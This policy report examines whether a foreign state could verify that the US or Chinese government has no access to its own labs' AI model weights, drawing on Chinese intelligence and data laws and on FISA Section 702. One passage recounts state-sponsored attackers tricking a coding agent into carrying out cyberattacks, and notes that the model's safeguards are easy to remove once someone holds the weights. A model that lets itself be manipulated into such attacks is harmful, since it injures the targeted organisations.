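# Can a foreign state verify that a government has no access to its own AI labs' model weights?

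## What does it mean for a government to have access to its own AI labs' model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They set how strongly each part of the model's network affects the next, and a chatbot uses billions or trillions of them to compute its answers from a user's text. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the parameters "that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

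States that want to limit the dangers of AI may one day promise each other that their labs will keep model weights from anyone who might misuse them. But every lab has a host government, whose laws it must obey because it is based there. For the most advanced labs, that government is the United States or China. A host government can make demands that no hacker can make, and it may be able to forbid the lab to mention them. A foreign verifier (another state, or a body acting for several states) would therefore have to find out whether the host government itself holds the weights. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what counts as access.

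### The size of a copy

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The trained model is a file, so copying it costs almost nothing.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, gives an idea of how large a model's weights are. The developer's own description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores the weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight, so 2.8 trillion of them take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference is that MXFP4 also stores an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes.

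A pocket-sized two-terabyte drive can hold all of this, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network line at full speed can move it in about 21 minutes.

Using the copy takes more equipment than storing it, though perhaps less than one would expect. Dell lists one of its servers, the XE9780 with Nvidia B300 chips, as compatible with K3. Serving a whole intelligence agency or army would take more. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of Congress that national security work needs computing power that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". He cited a press report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. Governments are now buying chips, without which the weights are of little use to them.

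Copying a model's weights leaves the lab's own file unchanged, and the model keeps running for customers. An inspector can weigh a stock of uranium and notice that some is missing, but can't detect copied weights this way. The lab's computers may log the copying, but the lab keeps those logs.

### What a state would promise, and why others would care

A weight-security obligation is a promise, in an agreement between states, to keep labs' model weights from unauthorised parties. Proposals for verifying AI agreements include it because monitoring how states use models is difficult in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that such monitoring has to cover every machine that runs the model, so one unmonitored copy defeats it. The paper suggests confining the weights to a few places, such as the data centre that trained the model. Security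 there would have to be very strong, and another party would have to be able to verify that it holds against insiders too. Security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to build.

An agreement that restricts access to model weights has to specify who is authorised. If the host government is authorised, it can hold a copy without breaching the agreement. The remaining difficulties arise when the government is not authorised, or when other states signed believing it was not.

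A foreign state's most obvious worry is what the government would do with the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign because the attackers were using a model on its service. If they had held the weights, they could have run the same operation on their own machines with no developer watching. They could also have removed the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues say this is much easier with the weights.

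A government could also use a copy of the weights to hide a lead. If two states agree to hold back models above a certain level of ability, one of them could keep a copy of its best lab's unreleased model, run it in a facility that no inspector visits, and train it further on classified data. The other state would see only the products on public sale and misjudge how far behind it is. The copy might also help other domestic developers, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build the model (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). Suspicion may do much of the same damage even if no government has a copy, because a state that believes its rival has secretly taken weights from the rival's own labs has a reason to take its own labs' weights too.

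A copy in a ministry or at a defence contractor is also another target for theft, and the lab that trained the model may have no say in how well the new holder guards it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, but they also reported research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Whether a government copy increases the risk depends on where it is kept. Governments have classified threat intelligence that labs lack, and some government computers have no connection to the internet. A copy on one of those could well be safer than the lab's original. A foreign verifier is unlikely to know which kind of computer holds the copy.

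### How a government gets in, and how far

Most work on weight security is about theft by outsiders, such as criminals, foreign intelligence services, or employees they have bribed. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and the top item was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. In this literature the host government is mostly the lab's ally. It shares secret intelligence, helps vet staff, and pays for protection that no company could justify commercially. This help seems sensible, and a lab facing a foreign intelligence service may have little chance without it, but it also brings officials closer to the weights. A state that presses its rival to guard against theft may therefore be increasing the rival government's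 involvement in the lab.

A host government could break in too, but it has two easier ways to get access. With compelled access, a law or an order requires the lab to hand something over. China and the United States both have laws that might be used for this, though how far they cover weights depends on legal details. With voluntary access, the lab agrees, by contract or informally.

The best-documented case of voluntary access is OpenAI's delivery of the weights of o3, then one of its leading models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which a contractor runs for the US Department of Energy. No court or agency ordered the transfer, and OpenAI had never released the weights to the public. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Joshua Keating, Vox, April 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought them to the laboratory in locked metal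 briefcases in May 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, as a resource shared with the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The work includes studies of how plutonium ages.

It is harder to say what access the government got at Los Alamos, because there are two levels of access. With service access, the government uses a model that the lab runs. It sends requests and receives answers, as any customer does, and the lab can log the requests, refuse some of them, change the model or close the account. With custody, the government possesses the weights, and the lab can do none of this unless the government lets it. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of ways to share a model, from allowing no outside use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to letting anyone download it. Outside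 users can adjust a model through some of these interfaces, but the weights leave the developer only when it offers them for download.

Los Alamos does not fit neatly on that ladder. According to Vox, its scientists type questions at their desks much as they would with the public ChatGPT, so for them the model is a service. But the weights are on a government machine at a government site. If OpenAI encrypted them so that the chips can use them but administrators cannot read them, the arrangement is still close to service access. If an administrator can copy the files to another drive, the government has custody. A foreign verifier could learn from the laboratory's announcement, which describes the research and the hardware, that the model is on site, but not whether the government has custody of the weights.

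Service access alone can also let a government copy some of a model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which doesn't require the stronger model's weights. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A host government with a contract that allows heavy use could try the same on its own labs' models without breaking a promise that covers only weights.

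### "Has not" and "cannot"

A verifier might want to confirm that the government has not taken the weights, or that it cannot take them. Neither claim implies the other, even though the second sounds like a stronger version of the first.

The claim that a government "has not" obtained the weights is about the past. A single government copy makes it false, and that copy could be on any drive in the country. The claim also goes out of date quickly. If a file the size of K3 can cross a network in 21 minutes, a correct finding may be false a few hours later, and the claim has to be checked again for every new model the lab trains.

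The claim that a government "cannot" access its labs' weights is about the future, and it concerns law and state power as much as computer security. Even if a lab encrypts its weights so well that no official could read them unaided, officials can still go to the people who hold the keys. If the keyholders refuse, a court may order them to comply, and if the law gives the court no such power, the legislature can change the law. A government in a hurry may act without waiting for the legislature. For the claim to be true, there must be no legal route to the weights, now or later, and the state must be unable to take them by force. States do not usually give up this much power over companies on their own soil, and it is hard to think what evidence would convince a rival that one had done so.

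In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as proof that a state that hosts frontier labs can cut off other countries' access within days, including that of allies. The directive was about who could use the models, and did not require Anthropic to give the government any weights. It is still strong evidence against casually assuming that a government cannot get them, because a government that can take a lab's best products off the world market at short notice has plenty of leverage if it decides to ask for the weights.

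Showing that a government cannot obtain the weights from today onwards also does not show that it has not obtained them already. If a lab installed perfect security tomorrow, and the law changed so that nobody could order the lab to give access, a copy that the government took last year would still work. A verifier would therefore need to establish "has not" as well as "cannot".

### When the weights are public

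Once a lab publishes a model's weights, any government can get them. Moonshot put K3's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, and since then anyone with enough disk space has been able to download a copy, including the Chinese and US governments. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether Beijing has secret access to K3. Moonshot's licence requires larger businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, as Willison describes, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights, and Moonshot can't take them back. An agreement that required labs to keep weights secure would have to forbid this kind of release, at least for the models it covered.

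Customers could use K3 from 16 July, but Moonshot didn't publish its weights until eleven days later. Until then, including during the months of development, K3 was a closed model like any American lab's, and an outsider had no obvious way to tell whether the Chinese government had a copy of the weights. Publication settles that question only for the version published, so it remains open for any model that a Chinese company has trained but not released.

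American labs publish some weights too, including Meta's Llama models and two models OpenAI released in August 2025. But the strongest American models are closed, and the difference in ability has been large enough for a government to care about. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared K3 with leading closed models on 41 recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best closed models produced one for about twenty of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so the result is a better guide to what a government with custody would have than to what an ordinary customer gets.

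For now, the question matters more for the United States, where the leading labs keep the weights of their best models private for as long as they sell those models. In China, it applies to the weights that labs have not published, and a foreign verifier would first have to find out what unpublished models exist.

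## What can Chinese law require an AI lab to hand over?

Several Chinese laws oblige companies to help the police and the intelligence services. None mentions model weights, but some are broad enough to cover a lab's unpublished models. Lawyers disagree about what would happen to a company that refused, and no published court ruling settles the question. Many lawyers think the wording of these laws matters less than it would elsewhere, because a company that objected would have nobody independent to appeal to.

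Foreign governments usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed it on 27 June 2017 and revised it in April 2018. In *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, Canada's intelligence service describes the law as China's first official authorisation of intelligence work.

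### What an intelligence officer may ask for

Under Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to the law", and must keep secret whatever they know of it. Article 14 gives the intelligence agencies a matching power, but English translations differ on how strong it is. In the Canadian version, the agencies may "request" necessary support. China Justice Observer (2020), a website on Chinese law, translates the verb as "require", and Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, translates it as "demand". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean any of these. The drafters didn't specify who decides what support is "necessary".

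Article 16 comes closer to covering model weights. Officers with the required papers may enter restricted places, question people, and, in the Canadian service's translation, "read or collect relevant files, materials or items". The Chinese word translated as "files" means archived records, so it doesn't settle whether the article covers computer files. But "materials" is a broad term, and "items" includes hard drives.

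Article 17 lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and premises. They have to return what they take and pay for any damage. These rules suit a lab's computers better than its weights, because an agency could copy the weights before returning the drive that held them. An agency that had a copy of a model but too few chips to run it might argue that a data centre counts as premises.

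All these powers serve "intelligence work", so whether they could be used to obtain a model depends largely on whether doing so would count as such work. Article 11 requires the agencies to collect information about foreign organisations and people, and anyone working with them, whose acts endanger China's security or interests. Model weights are not such information. If intelligence work were limited to this, an officer could perhaps ask a lab for a suspected spy's conversations with its chatbot, but would have trouble justifying a request for the model.

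Other articles are broader. Under Article 2, intelligence work supports major national decisions and helps protect a long list of interests, including economic and social development. Under Article 22, the agencies are to use science and technology to improve how they identify, screen and analyse intelligence. A language model can do much of this work, so if an agency wanted to sift intercepted messages with a lab's best unreleased model, it could present the weights as necessary support. It could also offer the lab a contract, because Article 12 lets the agencies set up cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them.

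Some articles restrain the agencies. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets. A lab's unpublished weights are surely a trade secret, but Article 19 doesn't forbid officers to collect trade secrets.

### Who has to comply

A May 2017 draft of China's National Intelligence Law listed "enterprises" among those who had to help with intelligence work. The final law has only "organisations". Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, treated the change as a concession, though he doubted that it would give companies much practical relief. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, takes "organisations" to cover every type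 of company in China, private or state-owned. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, also thinks the drafters chose a general word to leave nobody out. This broader reading seems more natural. A Chinese vice foreign minister accepted in 2019 that organisations had to assist intelligence work, even as he defended Chinese companies' conduct abroad.

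Moving the weights abroad would probably not put them out of the agencies' reach. Mannheimer Swartling concludes that the law could apply to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries, and that if it didn't, the agencies could instruct the parent company, which can order the subsidiary to cooperate or replace its managers. If a foreign company has a lab in China, the law binds the Chinese subsidiary but not the parent. The firm relied on an English translation and principles of international law, and it didn't examine what kind of help the law requires, so its report is useful mainly for determining who must comply.

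Citizens have the same duty as companies. An officer who wanted a copy of the weights could therefore go to an engineer with access to them instead of the lab's founder. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order by the American telecommunications regulator against the equipment maker Huawei, quotes a 2012 congressional report's warning that Chinese intelligence services "need only recruit working-level technicians or managers". The engineer would have to keep the request secret, so the head of the lab could honestly tell a foreign verifier that the government didn't have the weights even if it did.

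### What refusal would cost

Article 28 sets the penalties for anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The intelligence agency may recommend that an employer discipline the person, or the police or state security may issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days. If the obstruction amounts to a crime, criminal penalties follow. The article sets no fine for a company.

Refusing to help may not count as obstruction. Tanner points out that the drafters neither defined obstruction nor distinguished it from a failure to "support, assist, and cooperate". An executive who hides a hard drive from officers has probably obstructed them, but one who declines in writing to share the lab's model may only have failed to assist, for which the law sets no separate penalty.

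Tanner and Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, draw different conclusions from this gap. Tanner thinks the new law moved citizens' duties from "defense" to "offense". The Counterespionage Law of 2014 mostly required people to prevent spying against China, while the new law required them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. The law also leaves "intelligence" undefined, so almost anything could fall under it. Daum finds no mechanism in the law for enforcing the general duty in Article 7, and he doubts that its drafters meant to make ordinary companies and citizens take an active part in collecting intelligence.

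Daum has a good case based on the wording alone. Legislators who want to punish companies for withholding help usually state this and specify a fine, as they have in other Chinese laws. But his reading should give a lab limited reassurance. Staff asked for weights would only have to hand over something the lab already has, not spy on anyone. The police and state security officers who can order the detention would also be the first to decide whether a refusal was obstruction.

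Someone who thinks an officer has overstepped can report or accuse the officer under Article 27, and the authorities must investigate and reply. Tanner notes that companies may be limited to complaining to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the law contains no procedure for suspending an improper demand during review. A lab that handed over a model's weights and won its complaint six months later could not make sure that every copy was gone.

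### The laws that mention data

The argument over Article 7 may matter less for weights than its fame suggests, because other laws are more direct.

The Data Security Law of 2021 provides the clearest legal basis for demanding model weights. It defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which covers a file of weights. Under Article 35, police and state security organs that need data to protect national security or investigate crime may collect it after a strict approval procedure, and organisations and individuals must cooperate. Under Article 48, an organisation that refuses can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), with smaller fines for the staff responsible. These fines would be trivial next to the cost of training a leading model, so if they were the only consequence, a lab might rationally pay them and withhold the weights.

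The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016) requires network operators to give police and state security organs technical support and assistance in protecting national security and investigating crime. This requirement is in Article 30, which was Article 28 until amendments passed in October 2025 took effect in January 2026. Any company that runs a chatbot online is a network operator. "Technical support" more naturally describes installing a model on a government computer, or explaining how to run it, than handing over the weights. But an agency with a new model's weights would probably need such help, so this duty complements a duty to hand them over. Tanner wrote in 2017 that the Cybersecurity Law gave officials far more specific powers over corporate networks than the National Intelligence Law did, and that those powers reached proprietary code and other intellectual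 property.

Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting research on AI algorithms, training data and computing power, and the monitoring of AI's risks, but it creates no power to demand a model. Under Article 32, the internet regulator and other departments may use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. If an inspector copied weights while checking a lab's defences, passing them to the army would break this rule, but a foreign verifier could not tell whether this had happened.

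China's legislators widened the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023. According to NCSC (2023), the American government's counterintelligence centre, the law's definition of espionage used to cover state secrets and intelligence, and now covers any documents, data, materials or items related to national security. Article 26 lets state security officers consult and take such material, including data, when working against espionage. Under Article 59, anyone who refuses to hand over data is punished under the Data Security Law.

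Officials can use this law only if they suspect spying. Grounds for suspicion would not be hard to find at a leading AI lab, since foreign intelligence services have obvious reasons to want its models. An investigation meant to protect the lab from foreign spies could therefore give the Chinese government a lawful reason to ask for a copy of the lab's systems.

The National Security Law of 2015 may also require a lab to help the military. In China Justice Observer's (2020) translation, citizens and organisations must provide "necessary support and assistance" to the police, the state security organs and the relevant military organs. They must also provide facilities for state security work.

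These laws all allow demands for a particular purpose, usually national security or a criminal investigation. They were apparently designed for collecting evidence, such as a suspect's messages or a company's records, not for obtaining a product that an agency would keep and run for years. A lab's lawyer could fairly object that demanding model weights is closer to confiscation than to data collection. But officials decide what national security requires, and China's official definition of it extends to the economy, society, technology and culture.

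### What the Huawei lawyers argued

Most of the legal argument about these duties concerned Huawei and predates worries about model weights. The American government feared that Beijing could make the company build secret backdoors into the telephone networks it sold abroad. In May 2018 Huawei gave the FCC an opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law gave Beijing no such power. Yang (2019) put the opinion's main claims to other lawyers for the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*

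Zhong Lun mainly argued that no Chinese law lets the authorities demand a backdoor. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called this argument "disingenuous" because it didn't address the wider duty to cooperate. Even if the argument is right about Huawei, it would give an AI lab little protection. Huawei would have had to alter its products and betray its foreign customers to install a backdoor, whereas a lab surrendering its weights would only have to hand over a file from a computer in China. The lawyers Yang interviewed thought a demand for data stored in China would be especially hard to refuse, and one of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said Huawei "cannot refuse".

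Zhong Lun also pointed to the protection of companies' lawful interests. That protection could be more useful to a lab, since its weights may be its most valuable asset and a copy in the wrong hands could ruin its business. Yang replied that technology companies in China routinely give up data against their own interests and their customers'. In 2005 the journalist Shi Tao received a ten-year sentence after Yahoo supplied information about his emails.

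Zhong Lun also claimed that the National Intelligence Law does not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and staff, but this would make no difference to a lab whose weights are in Beijing or Hangzhou. Its other claim was that the authorities may demand help with counter-espionage only for clear and specific goals. If Chinese agencies kept to this, they could not ask for a model just because it might be useful. But Yang notes that the authorities have stretched national security to cover investigations of charity workers and of Chinese citizens working for foreign media.

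Huawei presented the opinion as independent and said that Clifford Chance, a large London law firm, had reviewed it. Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but said it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, an article by the Czech China research project Sinopsis, quotes the review's disclaimer that it should not be taken as a legal opinion on Chinese law. Sinopsis also objects that Zhong Lun's managing partner was deputy secretary of the firm's Communist Party organisation. His party role is a reason to read the opinion carefully, but it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

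The FCC rejected Huawei's case in June 2020. It found that the law is vague where a narrow law would be specific, and that Huawei's own interpretation could not bind the Chinese government. It added that it would have found a threat even if the law had a more benign meaning. The FCC was deciding whether American subsidies should pay for Huawei equipment, and a risk was enough for that decision. The order is therefore evidence of how a rival state reads Chinese law when it has reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't show that Chinese agencies have used the law this way.

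### Could a lab go to court?

Donald Clarke, a George Washington University professor who has studied Chinese law for more than forty years, thinks most of this argument misses the point. He wrote a long reply to Zhong Lun's opinion in March 2019. *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*, a blog post that reproduces the reply's introduction, also quotes him on the "whole variety of pressures" the government can put on a company without prosecuting anyone. He also objected that the opinion covered the central government but not what provincial and local governments might demand. That could matter for AI, because many labs depend on a city or province for land, electricity and investment.

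Clarke mainly argues that a legal limit on the state protects a company only if somebody with power over the state will enforce it. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that China's courts can't do this because they are themselves "an arm of the state". On this view, Articles 8 and 19 of the National Intelligence Law are instructions from the state to its own officers, which they may follow or not. The FCC quotes Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, warning judges to resist the Western ideas of separation of powers and judicial independence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report to Congress, likewise concludes that the Communist Party uses law to increase the state's power, not to constrain it.

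Huawei commissioned a rebuttal, which Reynolds summarises, arguing that the Administrative Procedure Law would let the company sue the government if officials tried to make it install spyware. The rebuttal cited a public court directory with millions of cases in which companies had sought relief from official acts. Chinese companies do sue government bodies, and sometimes they win. But suing a city government over a permit is very different from defying the Ministry of State Security. A partner at a Chinese law firm, who asked Yang for anonymity, said of a refusal by Huawei that "China does not have such a litigation path".

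Clarke also has prominent opponents, including Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who filed a statement that Clarke describes as largely supporting Huawei. The two had already disagreed in an American case over whether CYBERsitter, a software company that accused the Chinese government of stealing its work, could get a fair trial in China. Clarke (2023) recounts in *The Chinese Legal System in U.S. Courts* that the judge accepted deLisle's view that it could and called Clarke's evidence "speculative".

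Clarke had been an expert witness in many such cases, which led him to study how American judges decide the matter. He collected 60 cases in which a defendant wanted a lawsuit moved to China, and judges agreed in 37 percent of them. When the parties argued over whether China's courts were adequate, those defending the courts won slightly more often than they lost. These rulings give deLisle little independent support, because Clarke read the filings behind them and found that judges had seldom heard from any expert and had often relied on earlier cases that didn't show what people cited them for. Most of the disputes were also between private parties. A lab trying to keep something from its government would need a court that could stop an intelligence agency, and a Chinese court may be unable to do that even if it can decide a contract dispute fairly.

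Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said the company would "definitely say no" to an official demand for confidential information on customers, and that it would be up to the authorities to go to court if they disagreed, Courthouse News reported. He also said Huawei had never received a request for improper information. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, apart from companies that left China altogether. That could mean that the agencies ask for little, that companies always comply, or that refusals stay secret. Clarke's explanation fits best with what Chinese judges and officials say about the courts, but the absence of cases can't prove it.

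If he is right, better legislation would give a foreign verifier little reassurance, because Chinese agencies could ask for the same help even if Beijing repealed Article 7. Carlsson thinks the 2017 law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies find it hard to resist because of custom and the distribution of power. The Canadian service also says the law largely put on paper what the agencies had long done.

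### Influence without an order

The Chinese government has so much power over companies that it may not need to order anything. The Communist Party has committees inside companies, and Huawei told the FCC that every company operating in China, foreign or domestic, must have one. Huawei said this to reassure the FCC that it was not a special case. The FCC replied that foreign companies had complained of party committees "guiding" their Chinese affiliates, and that a company based in China would be even easier to influence. A party committee inside a lab could tell officials which unpublished models exist.

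Officials can also gain influence over a lab through state investment. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought one percent of a key Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company and the developer of the Doubao models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A director can ask managers questions that a one percent shareholder normally couldn't. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, took money in March 2025 from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These investments don't show that any investor asked for weights, but they give officials and labs plenty of opportunities to agree on access without a written demand. Such access would look voluntary even if the lab felt it had no choice.

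Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. When regulators inspect a service, Article 19 of the rules requires its provider to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and to supply "necessary" technical and data support. Regulators mainly want to know whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content, which they can test by asking it questions. They would not normally need the weights, though the wording could be read to include them. The rules don't apply to models that a lab develops without offering them to the public, which are the models a rival state would worry about most.

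The authorities have also limited where AI staff can go. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might reveal confidential information. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told not to travel abroad freely. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. These measures kept people and technology in the country without transferring a model to the state. But a researcher who needs official goodwill to travel, or a founder who needs it to sell a company, is in a weak position to refuse a quiet request for a copy of the weights.

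There is no public case of a Chinese agency demanding an AI lab's weights, under these laws or informally. An agency would have no reason to ask for published weights, but it might want an unreleased model, or a version of a published one from before the lab trained it to refuse harmful requests. Such a demand could go to a handful of people, all of whom would have a duty to keep it secret.

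## Do Section 702 and national security letters reach model weights?

Foreign governments worried about American access to data usually cite Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets US intelligence agencies make companies help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. It is poorly suited to getting an American lab's own weights, because the agencies may not target an American company. It is much better suited to collecting foreigners' conversations with American chatbots, and it might reach the weights of a foreign lab that rents storage from an American cloud company. A national security letter, the other power people often mention, is an FBI demand that doesn't need a judge's approval, but it covers only a few kinds of records.

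### From certification to collection

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate committee found that the government had spied on Americans because of their political views. For most surveillance under the act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has to approve each target. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure that replaced it.

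The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which contains rules on whom the agencies may target, how they must handle information about Americans they pick up along the way, and how they may search what they have collected. The court then either approves the certification for up to a year or tells the government to fix it. The judges never see a list of the people the agencies will target.

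Once the government has an approved certification, it can send a company a directive, a written order to provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance" that the collection needs. Analysts pick a foreigner abroad who they expect will have useful information and find an email address or another account that the person uses. The company then hands over the account's communications. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the agencies collect from hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection.

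Agencies using Section 702 may only look for "foreign intelligence information", which FISA defines in two parts. The first covers information that helps the United States protect itself against attack, sabotage, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, foreign spying and, since 2024, the international drug trade. The second, which is broad and matters for foreign labs, covers information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American defence, security or foreign affairs.

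A company can challenge a directive before the court, which has 30 days to decide. A company that instead refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, far more than the fines in China's Data Security Law.

American companies have used this right. Yahoo fought a directive under Section 702's predecessor and lost in 2008. Another company, whose name is still officially secret, won in 2022, when the court ruled that it was not the kind of business that could receive a directive. The appeals court agreed in 2023, but Congress undid the victory in 2024 by changing the definition of which businesses qualify. Nobody has found a comparable defeat for a Chinese intelligence agency.

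### Which companies can receive a directive

The government can send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, the term covered phone companies, services for sending messages, companies offering computer storage or processing to the public, and any other communication provider with access to messages in transit or in storage. The New York Times reported that the company that won in court ran data centres for cloud computing. Such a company may house the machines that carry other people's messages without being a communication provider itself.

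The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 closed this gap. It extended the law to any other service provider with access to equipment "that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Critics pointed out that almost any business with access to an internet router could now qualify, including an office landlord. The Justice Department promised senators that it would use the new wording only for the type of company involved in the court case. That promise isn't part of the law, so a later administration could drop it.

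A lab with a public chatbot probably counted as a provider even before 2024. The chatbot processes users' text on the lab's computers and usually stores the conversations, which sounds very much like offering storage and processing to the public. No published ruling confirms this for an AI lab, but the 2024 wording makes it hard to argue otherwise. The operator of the lab's data centre almost certainly counts too. The hardest case is a lab that trains models but has no customers yet, like some of the best-funded start-ups. It may not be a "service provider", though the cloud company whose machines it rents would be.

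The definition also includes a provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents, so its wording would allow the US government to send a directive to an engineer. Chinese authorities could likewise send an engineer a request under China's National Intelligence Law.

A lab that qualifies as a provider has to help the government collect from a lawful target but doesn't have to give the government whatever the lab owns.

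### An expired law that still operates

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and the 2024 act set it at 20 April 2026. Congress then passed short extensions while members argued over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. A compromise seemed possible until President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Democrats refused to renew the law while he was the choice, and it expired on 12 June.

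Collection continued after the lapse because orders and directives already in force remain so until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Members of Congress and their aides say the court approved a new one-year certification in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing court orders run until 17 March 2027. Until then, the court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it doesn't. Companies also remain protected from customer lawsuits, so they have little reason to test whether the lapse released them from their duty to comply.

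The administration wants Congress to restore Section 702 before Democrats take control in January 2027. In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to do so (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the measure to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted a vote before January, and predicted that the new Congress would pass "a very different 702" (quoted in Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026).

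On 6 December, dozens of House members from both parties asked their leaders not to attach the renewal of Section 702 to a must-pass bill (Prager, 2026, *Bipartisan Group Opposes Renewal of Warrantless Spying in End-of-Year Bills*). As of 8 December, Congress had not restored the law.

For AI labs, the terms of any renewal matter as well as its date. One bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. Another, S. 3893, would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider, which might exclude some data centres again.

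If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March 2027. A foreign state would be unwise to rely on that requirement. In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, to have an executive order drafted "if necessary" to fill the gap. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications in bulk outside FISA, without Congress's permission and on its own legal theories. The public learned of this only in 2005.

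### Why an American lab's weights are a poor fit

Section 702, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, bars the agencies from targeting "United States persons" anywhere, or anyone known to be in the United States. FISA counts companies as persons, and a company incorporated in the United States is a United States person unless a foreign government openly controls it. The agencies therefore may not target OpenAI or Anthropic under Section 702, because both companies are United States persons and are known to be in the United States.

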